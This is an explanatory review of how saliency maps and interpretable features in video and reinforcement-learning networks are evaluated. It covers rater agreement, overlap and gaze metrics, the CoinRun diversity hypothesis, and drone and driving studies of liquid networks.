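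Experts often disagree. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, five gastroenterologists gave their views on several types of explanation. Three were positive about Grad-CAM heatmaps, one had mixed feelings and one was negative. One of the five preferred no explanations.

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

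κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers in *LungCraft* agreed on 83% of six lung-scan heatmaps, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.45. Kappa is low when raters approve nearly everything, because they would then agree most of the time by chance. For example, if one reviewer accepts all six maps and the other accepts five, they agree on 83% of the maps. Chance agreement is also 83%, so kappa is 0. The *LungCraft* reviewers' kappa was higher than this, so they presumably used more than two grades. Six cases are too few to show whether the reviewers agree reliably.

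### Overlap with labelled objects and body parts

Comparing the map with outlines drawn before anyone saw it leaves less room for opinion. Lee and colleagues used existing boxes around the hands and objects in clips from Something-Something V2. For each clip, they took the ten concepts that contributed most to the network's answer and counted a box as covered if at least one of those concepts' paths started inside it. The paths covered 64.5% of the hand boxes and 63.5% of the object boxes. Pose sequences covered 42.3% of the hand boxes but only 7.6% of the object boxes.

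Ten random concepts covered 29.1% of the hands and 28.5% of the objects. Some of this overlap comes from the method itself, which keeps only points that move strongly in the foreground, where hands and objects usually are. The score also ignores paths that start outside the boxes, so paths scattered over the whole frame would score very well.

The alternative is to measure what share of the map's total brightness falls inside the outline. This penalises scattered maps, but a map with a single bright dot inside the outline scores 100%. Low scores on similar measures can match experts' complaints. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a non-video study of a muscle disease, overlap scores for seven radiologists ranged from 0.05 to 0.41, and the radiologists complained of "very broad and generic" highlights.

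Any overlap score also depends on what someone chose to outline. Li and colleagues found a basketball classifier that relied on the backboard. If the outline had been drawn around the player, this would have counted as a failure, even though a backboard is a reasonable sign of basketball.

### Steadiness over time

Overlap in single frames doesn't show how a heatmap changes as the video plays. As Lee and colleagues point out, viewers have to work out the role of movement from how the highlights change between frames. This makes moving heatmaps hard to follow, especially if the highlights jump around.

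In *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation*, Noh and Chan (2026) propose four scores for heatmaps over heart ultrasound videos (echocardiograms). Their networks outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. Each score covers a sequence of T = 5 heatmaps, H₁ to H₅.

- **Consistency** is the average correlation between one heatmap and the next: C = 1/(T − 1) Σ corr(Hₜ, Hₜ₊₁).
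- **Centre movement** is the average distance that the heatmap's centre of mass, cₜ, travels between frames: M = 1/(T − 1) Σ ‖cₜ₊₁ − cₜ‖.
- **Overlap with the ventricle** is the share of the heatmap's brightness inside the ventricle's outline.
- **Overlap between frames** compares the brightest 20% of one heatmap with the brightest 20% of the next. It divides the area they share by the area they cover together.

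They compared a network that processes each frame separately with one that combines five frames. Both outlined the ventricle about equally well. These are the results for Grad-CAM maps when the frames were eight apart in the original video:

| Where the map comes from | Consistency | Centre movement | Overlap with the ventricle | Overlap between frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-frame network, before combining frames | 0.123 | 20.0 | 0.278 | 0.215 |
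| Five-frame network, after combining frames | 0.238 | 15.1 | 0.165 | 0.182 |
| Five-frame network, near the output | 0.930 | 1.5 | 0.914 | 0.848 |
| Single-frame network, near the output | 0.904 | 2.1 | 0.961 | 0.988 |

The same network thus looks very unsteady or very steady depending on which layer the map comes from. Noh and Chan admit that their scores cannot explain the difference. Maps from the inner layers may jump because the features really change as the network combines information over time, or because Grad-CAM is unstable there. Noh and Chan suggest comparing the maps with independent measurements of the heart's movement.

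Their results for the single-frame network support this suggestion. That network has no features that develop over time, but its consistency fell from 0.991 for neighbouring frames to 0.890 for frames ten apart, probably because the heart had moved further. A useless map could also score well. A bright spot that never left the centre of the screen would have perfect consistency and no centre movement, while an accurate map of a tennis swing should move with the racket.

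The overlap with the ventricle also needs caution, because a network trained to outline the ventricle will almost inevitably have maps near its output that cover it. Noh and Chan accept that the score may partly reflect the task. Experts also outlined the ventricle in only two frames of each video, and another network supplied the remaining outlines.

### Comparing maps with human attention

With eye tracking, researchers don't have to decide in advance which objects matter. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, used it to study agents that play Atari games. They made saliency maps by blurring patches, as Greydanus and colleagues had done, and scaled each map so that its values add up to 1. They compared each saliency map with a human attention map, a heatmap of where people look, using two common measures.

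The correlation coefficient (CC) is 1 when the two maps rise and fall together, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when they are exact opposites. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is 0 for identical maps and grows as they differ. If P is the network's map and Q is the human one, then

CC = covariance(P, Q) / (σ_P × σ_Q)

KL = Σ Q × ln(Q / P)

where σ is the standard deviation of a map's values. In practice, KL includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. Take a frame divided into four cells, with the ball in the first:

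| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | CC | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human attention | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
| Network A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.33 | 1.17 |
| Network B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

To calculate CC for network A, we first subtract the average of 0.25 from every value in both maps. The human map becomes 0.45, −0.15, −0.15, −0.15 and the network's becomes −0.15, 0.45, −0.15, −0.15. Multiplying the two maps cell by cell and adding the products gives −0.09. The squares of each map's values add up to 0.27, so CC is −0.09 / √(0.27 × 0.27) = −0.33. For network B, the same steps give 0.09 / √(0.27 × 0.09) = 0.58.

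For KL, network A's first cell contributes 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.36 and its second contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) = −0.19. The other two contribute nothing, so the total is 1.17. Network B's first two cells contribute 0.39 and −0.14, for a total of 0.25.

KL mainly penalises a network for giving too little attention to what people look at, because it multiplies each cell's term by the human share. Network A's low share on the ball adds 1.36, while its excess attention to the second cell adds a small negative term. Excess attention still raises KL indirectly, because each map adds up to 1 and any extra share in the second cell leaves less for the first.

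CC penalises a network equally for giving a cell too little weight or too much. If the person's map were 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and the network's were 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, CC would still be 0.58, but KL would rise from 0.25 to 0.33 because the network would now give too little weight to a cell that the person looked at. KL can also exaggerate a single error. If a network gave the ball's cell exactly zero, that cell alone would add about 25 to KL with the constant that Guo and colleagues used. Neither measure accounts for distance, so network A would score the same if its peak were in the fourth cell, on the far side of the frame.

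Guo and colleagues chose KL as a second measure because gaze shows only part of what people attend to. People remember some things and only occasionally look back at them. In Breakout, players rarely look at the number of lives they have left, although they may know it, so an agent that highlights the counter has not necessarily made a mistake. Gaze is good but incomplete evidence of what matters. This is a particular problem when judging agents without memory, which need to get everything from their current input.

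The gaze recordings also have limits. Players' eye movements were rushed and inaccurate at the normal speed of 60 frames per second, so the recordings come from a version that gave players enough time to process each frame. Expert players also seldom get into the bad positions that agents do, so many of the frames that matter most have no recordings. Guo and colleagues therefore trained another network to predict human gaze and compared the agents' maps with its predictions. On held-out recordings, the predicted maps had a CC of 0.56 with real gaze, which is high for this field but far from perfect. Where an agent's map differs from the predicted map, the agent's map could therefore be closer to real gaze.

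A network may also resemble people simply because both follow whatever moves or stands out. Even untrained agents' maps had a correlation coefficient (CC) of 0.17 with the human maps. To test this explanation, Guo and colleagues compared the agents' maps with a map of movement and a map of colour, brightness and orientation.

### Predicting what the network will do

Viewers can say that an explanation makes sense without having learned anything from it. A task with a right answer tests whether they have. In a study of still images, *ConEx* (2026) showed participants an image with one concept highlighted and asked which of five candidate explanations matched it. They could choose up to three, or none. Someone who picked three at random would include the right one 60% of the time, so a high score means little unless the scoring corrects for guessing. The task tests whether people can recognise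 a concept, but not whether they can use it to predict what the network will do.

In a full prediction test, viewers see the explanation and predict what the network will output. The explanation succeeds if they predict better than viewers who saw the same material without it. Leavitt and Morcos cite two such studies on still images, in which saliency maps helped only weakly or not at all.

When viewers are asked to predict a network's output from a heatmap, those who know the right answer can score well without using the heatmap. If the network labels 90% of clips correctly, a viewer who ignores the heatmap and names the action will predict its output 90% of the time. Using equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly labelled clips reduces that to about 50%. With video, viewers must also watch the action and a moving heatmap at once, so a poor score may mean that the heatmap was uninformative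 or that they could not keep up with it.

Clinicians use explanations differently, to improve their own diagnoses. Khan, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Abstracts from the British Society of Echocardiography annual meeting 2025*, tested this with eight trainee cardiologists, who looked for signs of a heart attack in ultrasound clips. The trainees were right 77% of the time on their own, and the network was right 80% of the time. Seeing the network's prediction did not improve the trainees' performance. When they also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, their accuracy fell to 72%, and the share of healthy hearts they correctly identified dropped from 93.8% to 83.8%. With only eight readers, the size of the effect is uncertain. Khan and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps may not fit the way clinicians reason, though the moving colours may also have distracted the trainees from the heart.

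## Do networks whose features make sense to people generalise better?

There is a good argument that networks whose features make sense to people should generalise better. A feature can only help on new material if it is present there, and the things that recur across scenes are mostly things people have words for, such as coins, walls and enemies. An agent that repeatedly plays the same few levels of CoinRun can learn to jump whenever a certain patch of background scrolls into view, but that patch has no name and doesn't help on any other level. Across thousands of levels, a saw detector is far more useful, and a viewer will recognise the saws in the agent's map.

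Part of this argument, that ignoring irrelevant features improves generalisation, has some mathematical support from Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Convergence*. They treat a game as a set of underlying situations that the screen can draw in many ways, with different colours or backgrounds. An agent's R is the largest difference that the drawing alone can make to its choice of action:

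R = max D(μ_f(·|s), μ_f′(·|s)), over all situations s and all pairs of drawings f and f′

D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. In the toy game, one agent trains only on scenes where the coin is to its right on a red background and to its left on a cyan one. Suppose this agent has learned to respond to the background colour, and moves right with probability 0.9 on red and 0.1 on cyan, wherever the coin is. With two possible actions, D is ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. An agent that responds only to the coin has an R of 0.

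Xie and colleagues prove a lower limit on an agent's average reward over all drawings, and the limit rises as R falls. It is too loose to use for forecasting. One of the terms they subtract is 2r(1 − Z)/(1 − γ), where r is the largest reward for one step, γ is the discount on later rewards and Z is the share of drawings that the training covered. An agent can earn at most r/(1 − γ), so this term alone exceeds that maximum whenever training covered less than half of the drawings. They say they were not looking for the tightest limit. They also trained pairs of agents with a penalty for disagreeing about what to do, which should discourage habits that only one of the two learned. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, the penalty consistently improved performance on unseen levels.

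The argument also claims that relevant features are ones people can name. This depends on people as well as networks, and Xie and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate features. An agent with an R of 0 might respond to a small cluster of yellow pixels that appears only on coins. A viewer would call this a coin detector and be surprised when it missed a coin drawn in another style.

### The diversity hypothesis

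The researchers who trained the CoinRun agent arrived at their version of the argument by noticing which parts of its network they could interpret. Only the third of the five convolutional layers had features that were easy to make sense of. That layer picks out objects, and the game's level generator randomises how objects are arranged. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorised combinations of colours. It also has only a few simple rules, and the later layers mixed several objects together in ways the researchers found hard to decipher.

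They proposed the "diversity hypothesis", under which people tend to be able to interpret a network's features at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training material is varied enough at that level. They give different reasons for the "if" and the "only if".

The argument for the "only then" direction is based on overfitting. They expect people to understand features only if the features are fairly general, and a network trained on unvaried material doesn't need to learn general features because it can memorise the material instead. They are less sure of the "if" direction, because a feature also has to matter to the task, however varied the material is. They still expect this direction to hold very often in practice, because a lack of variety is usually what limits generalisation.

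The hypothesis explains where interpretable features come from. Using interpretability to predict generalisation means reasoning backwards, from the features to the training that probably produced them. This works only if features that people can't interpret seldom generalise, and if networks seldom develop interpretable features any other way.

### The CoinRun ratings

To test the idea, the CoinRun researchers trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000. They tested every agent on 10,000 levels drawn from its training set and 10,000 drawn from the full range the level generator can make. For each agent, a program calculated how much each activation in the third layer contributed to the agent's estimate of its chance of success, and grouped these contributions into eight features. Two of the researchers, who weren't told how many levels the agent had trained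 on, separately scored the features on whether they consistently picked out the same objects and whether their effect on the estimate made sense. The scores come in steps of 1.25%, a tenth of one feature, so the raters presumably gave partial marks.

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels. In the table, success is the average for the two agents and the interpretable share is the average of four scores (two agents, two raters).

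| Training levels | Success on unseen levels | Features rated interpretable | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 3.75% and 52.5% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6.25% and 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10% and 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 23.75% and 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 53.75% and 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75% and 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70% and 96.25% |

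Over the whole range, success and interpretability both rise, but at different points. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, success on unseen levels improved by 11 percentage points with no gain in interpretability. The apparent fall in interpretability from 20% comes from a single score of 52.5% for one of the 100-level agents, which the other rater scored at 8.75%. If we leave out that 52.5% and the same rater's scores for the first agent of every other pair, the averages for 100, 300 and 1,000 levels are 9%, 10% and 15%, at most a small rise.

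Agents trained on 3,000 levels completed nine out of ten unseen levels, though only about a third of their features made sense to people. Rejecting them for their odd features would have meant rejecting agents that mostly worked. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training levels, the share of interpretable features rose by 17 percentage points, while the success rate rose by only 1.3 points, which was still enough to halve the failures.

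Someone choosing between two networks will often know how much material each was trained on, and would want the features to help predict generalisation beyond that. The published scores allow a rough check, because two agents were trained on each number of levels. The agent with the more interpretable features did better on unseen levels in only three of the seven pairs. With 100 training levels, one agent averaged 31% for interpretability and completed 61.8% of unseen levels, while the other averaged 9% and completed 64.1%. Success rates within a pair never differed by more than 2.3 percentage points, so there was little difference to predict. Still, these data give no sign that the ratings help predict generalisation once the number of training levels is known.

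The raters' scores for the same agent also differed by 17 points on average. The CoinRun researchers call their results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". A rater could partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, because when an agent has memorised a level, its estimate of success rises smoothly as the end approaches. The researchers also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated it.

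The scoring is also somewhat circular. Raters marked a feature down if it gave weight to background objects, and the features of an agent trained on 100 levels did focus on them. The score therefore already includes an expert's opinion about which cues are shortcuts. People make similar judgements when they inspect a saliency map, but this means the ratings measure more than whether a feature is easy to recognise.

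The unseen levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the ratings don't show how an agent would behave under changed conditions, such as whether it would ignore a coin placed elsewhere.

Nobody seems to have repeated the ratings with more raters or other games, and later work mostly tests related ideas. *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (2024) examines whether agents group situations by meaning. It uses Procgen because earlier studies used Atari games, whose fixed scenes made it impossible to tell whether situations clustered by meaning or only by pixel similarity. This is a good reason to study interpretability in varied games, but the paper doesn't test whether variety produces interpretability.

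One follow-up by the CoinRun researchers went against the simple form of the hypothesis. They retrained the agent with randomly generated artwork for visual variety, hoping that pictures synthesised to excite its features would become recognisable. The pictures remained shapeless clouds of colour. Their explanation is that the agent could still solve the game by recognising small pixel patterns, so variety may only help when the task requires the network to deal with it.

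### Removing a feature to check its name

A rating of "interpretable" is a judgement of plausibility, so the CoinRun researchers also tested whether two features did what their names suggested. Each feature corresponds to a direction v in the layer's activity, a list of 32 numbers with one for each channel. They multiplied the weights of the following layer by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. P removes whatever part of the activity lies along v and leaves the rest, so the later layers no longer receive that feature. They did this once for the feature they had named as saws and once for the one they had named as enemies moving left, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the share of levels that ended in each kind of collision.

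| Agent | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the saw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly caused the failures you would expect from the feature's name. (Enemies can turn round, which may explain the extra collisions with those moving right.) These results are much better evidence than a heatmap would be that the agent relied on these features and that the researchers had named them correctly.

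However, the named features did not account for all of the agent's ability to detect saws. When the researchers made the saws invisible, the unedited agent hit one on 32.2% of levels, far more often than the agent without the saw feature did with the saws visible. The edited agent must have had other ways of detecting saws, which the researchers had not found. More editing brought it about halfway to full blindness to saws before its other abilities suffered. If the remaining detection relied on a shortcut, a viewer who had correctly identified the saw feature would not know about it.

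A correctly named feature can also respond to the wrong thing. The agent's estimate of success once jumped from 95% to 98% because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. Another time it dropped from 94% to 85% because the saw feature responded to the agent's own crouching figure. Neither error lasted long enough to affect play, but such lookalikes might be common in a game with different scenery.

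### Sensible maps in driving and flying

Researchers who build networks for cars and drones often present sensible maps and robust behaviour together. The best-known examples are liquid networks, which carry a state from frame to frame. Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, write the basic equation for the state h of one neuron as

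dh/dt = −σ(f)·h + tanh(u)·e

Here σ(f) is the rate at which the neuron's old state fades, tanh(u) is the influence of its inputs, and e is a constant. In a simpler network of this type f is fixed, but in a liquid network it depends on the current input, so the old state can fade quickly in one situation and slowly in another.

*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, by Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), used a network with only 19 control neurons to steer a car. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani reports that the network focuses on the curbside and the horizon, and calls this behaviour highly desirable. MIT CSAIL's *These neural networks know what they're doing* (2021) compares this focus with how a human driver looks, or should look, at the road. Grosu, in *Neural circuit policies*, describes the system as more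 generalisable, interpretable and robust than networks many times its size.

These are separate findings about the same network. The maps show that it attended to what a driving instructor would want it to, while the comparison with larger networks is about performance. The small network differed from the large ones in size, wiring and type of neuron, so even if it does drive better, the cause might be unrelated to what makes its maps look sensible.

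Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, ran more demanding tests with a drone. The networks learned from recordings of a human pilot flying towards targets in a wood in summer, autumn and winter. They then had to fly the drone about 10 metres to a red camping chair and keep it in view for 10 seconds. The tests took place in the same wood, another part of the woods, a campus lawn, and a brick patio with other chairs, some of them red. Each network made 40 attempts in each place. The last column gives the robustness ratio, which is the success rate on the patio divided by the rate in the training wood.

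| Network | Training wood | Other wood | Lawn | Patio | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% | 0.79 |
| NCP (liquid) | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% | 0.53 |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% | 0.33 |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% | 0.40 |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 0.35 |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The liquid networks did best on the patio, where the conditions had changed most. On the lawn, CfC was well ahead, but NCP did slightly worse than LSTM, a widely used recurrent network with gates that control what information it keeps. CfC reached the chair in nine of ten attempts from 20 metres, twice the training distance, and in two of ten from 30 metres. LSTM failed every time at both distances.

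Chahine and colleagues conclude that liquid networks extract the task from the images and drop irrelevant features, and they used saliency maps to assess how well each network understood the task. But the flight results would be the same whatever the maps looked like. To link the maps to the flight results, one would need to know whether maps made before the flights could be used to pick out the networks that later succeeded, including the better of the two liquid designs.

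A study of the same kind of drone shows that a map of one network might miss a lot about another of the same design. In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024) trained networks in simulation to fly to a coloured sphere, then turn left if it was red or right if it was blue. On a real lawn, the best liquid network succeeded in half of 40 attempts, while an LSTM succeeded in none. An appendix reports that they retrained the liquid network five times from different random starting points, and did the same with an LSTM that also received the time since the last frame. They then measured how many spheres in a row each network could follow in simulation, up to 100, after training with only one at a time.

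| Training run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid network | 94.4 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 94.2 | 7.2 |
| LSTM with timing | 9.9 | 9.8 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 6.2 |

Two of the five liquid networks were excellent and the other three were no better than the LSTMs, so the average of 41 spheres describes none of them. Quach and colleagues made no saliency maps, so it is unknown whether the two good networks' maps would have looked different. A behavioural test that started the target in a corner of the frame did separate them, with the good networks succeeding in all 100 attempts and the other three in 73 to 89. The same test would have been misleading for comparing designs, because ordinary LSTMs averaged 95% on it, yet the ordinary LSTM tested on longer routes followed only 1.4 spheres on average.

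Farsang and Grosu made the most extensive measurements of saliency maps. They trained nine types of recurrent network, each with 19 neurons, to keep a car in its lane, and drew saliency maps for summer and winter roads. In summer, the LSTM's maps included irrelevant parts of the picture, while those of most other networks mainly highlighted the road. In winter, the highlighted areas generally moved towards the roadside, and the maps of the LSTM and two similar networks highlighted unimportant areas off the road. They then added random noise to the images and used a similarity index to measure how much each map changed. The maps of their own extended liquid networks, called LRCs, changed least.

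All the networks had trained on both seasons, so only the noise was a distribution shift. For the noisy images, Farsang and Grosu report how stable the maps were, but not how often the networks crashed or left the lane. On ordinary held-out recordings, the error in the steering angle was 0.145 for the LSTM and 0.142 and 0.139 for the two LRCs, a small difference given how much the quality of their maps differed. The LTC, an older liquid design, kept most of its attention on the road in summer but had an error of 0.181. When sharp turns counted for more, the LTC had the lowest error by a narrow margin. Overall, networks with sensible-looking maps did not consistently steer more accurately.

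*Evaluating Domain-Shift Generalization of Liquid Neural Networks in Autonomous Driving* (2026) comes closer to what is needed, because it combines maps with driving under a real shift. The networks trained on small-scale indoor driving and then drove full-scale outdoors. Liquid networks transferred much better than gated networks such as LSTMs, which often crashed or strayed far off course. The study also found that the liquid networks' internal representations were more closely aligned with the task and more stable across the two settings. However, it used the maps to explain a known difference in driving, which is easier than predicting one. It also compares two families of networks, and Quach and colleagues' results suggest that the differences within a family can be just as large.

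### Do networks need units that people can name?

Experiments on still images suggest that a network can generalise well without parts that are easy to name. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied units, which in a convolutional network are the filters with their activation grids. They measured how selective a unit is for one class of image with the index

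selectivity = (a − b)/(a + b)

where a is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and b is its average activity for all the others. A unit that averages 0.8 for cats and 0.2 for everything else scores 0.6 and invites the name "cat detector". A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0.

They then silenced units one at a time. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, silencing the selective units tended to do less damage than silencing the others (a rank correlation of −0.43 between selectivity and damage). In a network that classifies handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated (0.10). Someone who explained these networks by pointing to their most selective units would have picked units that could mostly be silenced with little damage.

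Morcos and colleagues silenced more and more of each network's units in random order and found that how well the network held up did predict its accuracy on held-out images. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks with various training settings, the rank correlation was 0.91. Measuring this resilience requires no new images or human interpretation. The researchers reason that a network that memorises its examples must use more of its capacity, so random damage is more likely to hit something it needs. They tested the link with generalisation only for new images of the same kind as the training images.

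Silencing a unit in a trained network doesn't show whether the network needed to develop such units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded the units' average selectivity. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of a large photograph collection, lowering the average from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy on held-out images from 51.6% to 53.6%. At 0.12, accuracy was the same as without the penalty, and below about 0.10 it fell. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at the strongest reduced it to about 25%. They also checked that the networks had not moved the selectivity into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos later reported that less selective networks coped better with natural kinds of image corruption, so the finding extends to at least some changed conditions.

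This counts against taking easily named units as a sign of quality, but it doesn't bear on much of the diversity hypothesis, because selectivity for a class is only one way for a unit to make sense. A saw, for example, is a feature of a CoinRun level, not a label the agent has to produce. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features. Other studies did, and they give some support to the opposite view. Leavitt and Morcos cite one in which image networks with more units tuned to the orientation of edges generalised better. Morcos and colleagues discuss another in which networks with more units tuned to human concepts did better on a dataset of actions, but they point out that those networks may simply have been larger and deeper.

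Forcing a network to be selective is also different from finding selectivity in one that trained freely, because a penalty or reward for selectivity can disrupt learning in other ways. The CoinRun features appeared without any pressure to be interpretable. Each was close to a single channel of the network, and removing the saw feature made collisions with saws about 34 times as common. A unit that people can name may therefore be essential to the network's performance. But the absence of such units is a poor reason to expect failure, since the photograph networks classified new images just as well with a third of their usual selectivity.

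## Does attending where people look predict success in new situations?

Expert gaze can be used to test the link between sensible features and good performance without asking anyone to rate features. If the link holds, agents whose saliency maps resemble a map of expert gaze should play better than others. Guo and colleagues tested this in six Atari games. They trained 540 agents in all, varying the random starting point and the weight given to later rewards. They also saved copies of the standard agents at successive stages of training and compared each copy's maps with their model of expert gaze on 100 frames per game.

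Averaged over the games, the correlation between the two maps (CC) rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after it, still well below the CC of 0.56 between the gaze model and real gaze. The agents' scores rose too, and across the saved stages, similarity and score had an average correlation of 0.81. When Guo and colleagues replaced the gaze map with a map of movement, the average was 0.40. Across finished agents trained with other algorithms, similarity to gaze and score had an average correlation of 0.63.

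| Game | Gaze similarity and score, during training | Movement similarity and score, during training | Gaze similarity and score, across other algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Frostbite | 0.79 | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Seaquest | 0.82 | −0.12 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The results behind these averages varied widely between games. In Breakout, Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man, similarity to plain movement correlated with the score nearly as well as similarity to human gaze did. Gaze was clearly better only in Frostbite and Seaquest, and in Frostbite the correlation across other algorithms was weak enough that it could have been due to chance. The sixth game, Montezuma's Revenge, is missing because its agents never scored a point, although their maps still became more like the human ones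 during training.

### Why a rising score is not a test of new situations

Similarity and score both rise as an agent trains, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other, as a child's shoe size and vocabulary do. To learn whether similarity predicts score independently of training time, one would have to compare agents that had trained for equally long.

The scores also come from the games the agents trained on, where a memorised routine can be enough to score well, as Greydanus and colleagues suspected in Pong. Such an agent's map may still highlight objects that a person would look at. Guo and colleagues used a version of the games that executes actions without randomness, which makes a memorised routine more likely to work.

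Their comparison of discount factors, where higher factors give later rewards more weight, avoids the problem of training time because it uses finished agents. Agents' maps were most like human gaze at a factor of 0.9, which also gave the highest average score. These agents scored 18% more in Ms. Pac-Man and 15% more in Seaquest than agents with the usual setting of 0.99, but the usual setting scored best in most of the games. The comparison across algorithms also uses finished agents, but all of these scores come from familiar games.

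The study also can't show whether the more human-like of two equally trained agents plays better. Guo and colleagues averaged the maps from agents with different random starting points because the maps were almost identical (an average CC of 0.92). But Quach and colleagues' drone networks differed greatly on longer routes when only the random starting point changed. If Atari agents vary that much in new situations, we couldn't predict it from their near-identical maps.

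A network whose attention resembles human gaze can also have a misleading test score. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a network, without using gaze data, to predict how memorable a short video is. They then compared its attention with the gaze of people watching the same clips. On the Memento10k dataset, the network's CC with human gaze was 0.46, close to the 0.49 between two groups of viewers. On the VideoMem dataset, both figures were 0.27. But when they checked 30 of VideoMem's held-out clips, 14 had a visually identical clip in the training set. A network could score well on those 14 by remembering, and the comparison with gaze did not reveal this.

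### Before failures and on unfamiliar screens

Guo and colleagues ran two further tests that are more directly relevant to this question. In one, they collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life, leaving out Freeway, which the agents played almost perfectly. They reasoned that if the agent's map resembles human gaze less than usual in these frames, the agent probably failed to detect something important. If the map resembles human gaze as much as usual or more, the agent probably detected the danger but chose the wrong action.

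In Montezuma's Revenge, where a character climbs ladders and avoids enemies, similarity between the agent's map and the gaze model's fell before failures. In one frame, the agent's map highlighted the foot of a ladder, while the gaze model highlighted the character and an approaching enemy. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, similarity rose before failures. The Ms. Pac-Man agent's map covered its character and the ghost about to catch it, but the agent still ran into the ghost. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the map covered the empty oxygen gauge, but the agent had not gone up for air.

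The diagnosis of poor perception in one game and poor decisions in the others is reasonable, but similarity may have risen for another reason. When a ghost is one step away, little else on the screen matters, so almost any competent player or agent will respond to it. The fatal mistake may also have come several seconds earlier, when the maps did differ. Whatever the reason, anyone using similarity to judge safety from moment to moment would have been most reassured in these two games just before the agent died.

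For the other test, Guo and colleagues took late-game frames from expert human play, at scores the agents had never reached. Similarity fell in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, where new objects appear. In Frostbite, the gaze model highlighted a polar bear the agent had never encountered, but the agent's map did not. Similarity rose in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, where late screens contain more of the same objects, moving faster. In Breakout, CC fell but the other measure, KL, hardly changed. This is consistent with an agent that still followed the ball and paddle but was disrupted by unfamiliar brick arrangements.

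These frames are a real distribution shift, and the results suggest that human-like attention carries over better to new arrangements of known objects than to new objects. However, the test only compares the agents' attention maps with human maps. The agents did not play on from the late-game frames, so nobody knows whether they would have played better where their maps stayed human-like.

### Training networks to look where people look

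If human-like attention helps a network generalise, training it to attend where people look should improve its results under distribution shift. Guo and colleagues suggested using human gaze for this training, and several groups have since tried it.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded people's eye movements while they played 15 Atari games, and trained networks to copy the players. The loss has two parts:

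L = L_copy + λ · average of (A − g)²

L_copy penalises actions that differ from the player's, A is a map of where the network's last convolutional layer is most active, g is the gaze heatmap and λ sets how much gaze counts. The network needs no gaze data after training.

They also give a short proof of why this could work. If expert gaze never depends on misleading features, and the network's actions depend only on information in the gaze map, then the actions cannot depend on misleading features either. Neither assumption quite holds. Experts do get distracted, and a gaze map seldom contains enough information to choose an action, so the network has to keep other information, which may include misleading features.

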